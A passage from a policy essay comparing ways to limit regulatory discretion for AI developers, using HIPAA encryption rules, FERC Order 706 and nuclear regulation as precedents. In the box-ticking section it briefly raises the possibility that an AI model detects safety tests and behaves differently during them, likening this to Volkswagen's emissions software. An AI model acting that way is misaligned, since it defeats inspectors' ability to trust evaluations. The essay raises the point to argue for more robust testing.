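| Adopt or equivalent | A company uses the named safeguard or another that is as good | Somebody has to judge what is as good |
| Filed exception | A company tells the regulator why it is departing from the rule and what it is doing instead | Paperwork, and a file that attackers would like to steal |
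| Expiry date | Discretion ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it | The regulator may renew it out of habit |
| Automatic trigger | Discretion ends when a measurable condition is met | Companies may try to avoid meeting the condition |

HHS's advisory committee favoured "adopt or equivalent", which would have required a hospital to adopt a security measure or an equivalent one, closing the gap that lets it do neither. FERC's Order 706 added a requirement to notify the regulator. Requiring notice seems the better starting point for AI companies, since a regulator could answer every notice before the company went ahead. FERC relied on later audits partly because it had too many companies to check in advance.

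Expiry dates can apply to a single exception or to a whole category of discretion. MidAmerican, an energy company, suggested to FERC that companies could keep "reasonable business judgment" if they had a mitigation plan and a sunset clause. A similar clause might have helped in health care. If the addressable label had expired every five years unless HHS renewed it, HHS would have had to justify making encryption look optional in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. It might have been able to do so in 2008, when many organisations still lacked cheap tools, but it would have been much harder in 2018.

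An automatic trigger could define HHS's idea of ubiquity as a specific level of adoption. For example, encryption might become compulsory for hospitals once three-quarters of them used it. In Miller and Tucker's data, 57 per cent of hospitals reported using encryption in 2008, which would not have met a three-quarters threshold but would have met a threshold of half.

Making a safeguard mandatory once enough companies adopt it would work badly for AI. With only twenty companies, six could keep a safeguard optional for everyone by refusing to adopt it. Legislators should prefer conditions that companies can't easily control, such as a theft of model weights or a failed test at an outside laboratory.

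The designs can also be combined. A law on model weights could set a fixed minimum standard, let a company file an exception for equipment that can't meet it, and end each exception after a year. A company that still needed the exception would have to justify it again based on current prices and technology.

### Lock-in, box-ticking and the floor as a ceiling

Critics of early mandates worry about locking in bad rules, and nuclear power is a good example of that risk. Schuett and colleagues describe how US regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. These requirements did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people considered them too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. Nuclear regulators had started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with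 less expertise, so they have more reason to be cautious about setting detailed technical requirements.

But discretion can also outlast the reasons for granting it. The addressable label has lasted more than 23 years, far longer than HHS's original doubts about encrypting e-mail. Legislators should therefore set a review date for every important exemption as well as every important rule, and keep technical details in regulations or guidance, which officials can change more quickly than a statute.

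Mandates can also encourage invention. In the electricity case, Teltone, a supplier, told FERC that companies could add access logs and two-factor authentication to old substation equipment without replacing it. Teltone had a commercial interest in saying so, but a firm requirement encourages invention partly by giving suppliers that interest. FERC agreed that high standards should encourage technical solutions but warned against too much optimism about how soon they would arrive.

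Companies may treat a rule as a box-ticking exercise, satisfying its wording but missing its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars used software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. The danger is greater for AI, because a model may detect a test even if nobody designed it to. Inspectors should therefore vary their tests and examine how safeguards perform in ordinary use. Box-ticking also happens under flexible rules. Health organisations sent OCR template manuals even though the rule gave them wide discretion over how to comply.

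A legal minimum can also become the most that any company does, because companies may cut back to it when their competitors do. HHS describes its proposed requirements as "a floor of protections, not a ceiling", but that description won't prevent such cutbacks. Anthropic's investors, for example, might be less patient with its next voluntary delay if the law explicitly allowed the company to proceed without one.

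The best protection is to keep the specific requirements under a general duty to manage serious risks, as the EU does, so that a company can't defend an obviously dangerous release by proving it met the minimum. This leaves companies less certain about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues think the leading AI developers are rich enough to cope with that uncertainty, which would be hard for a clinic with two doctors and no IT staff.
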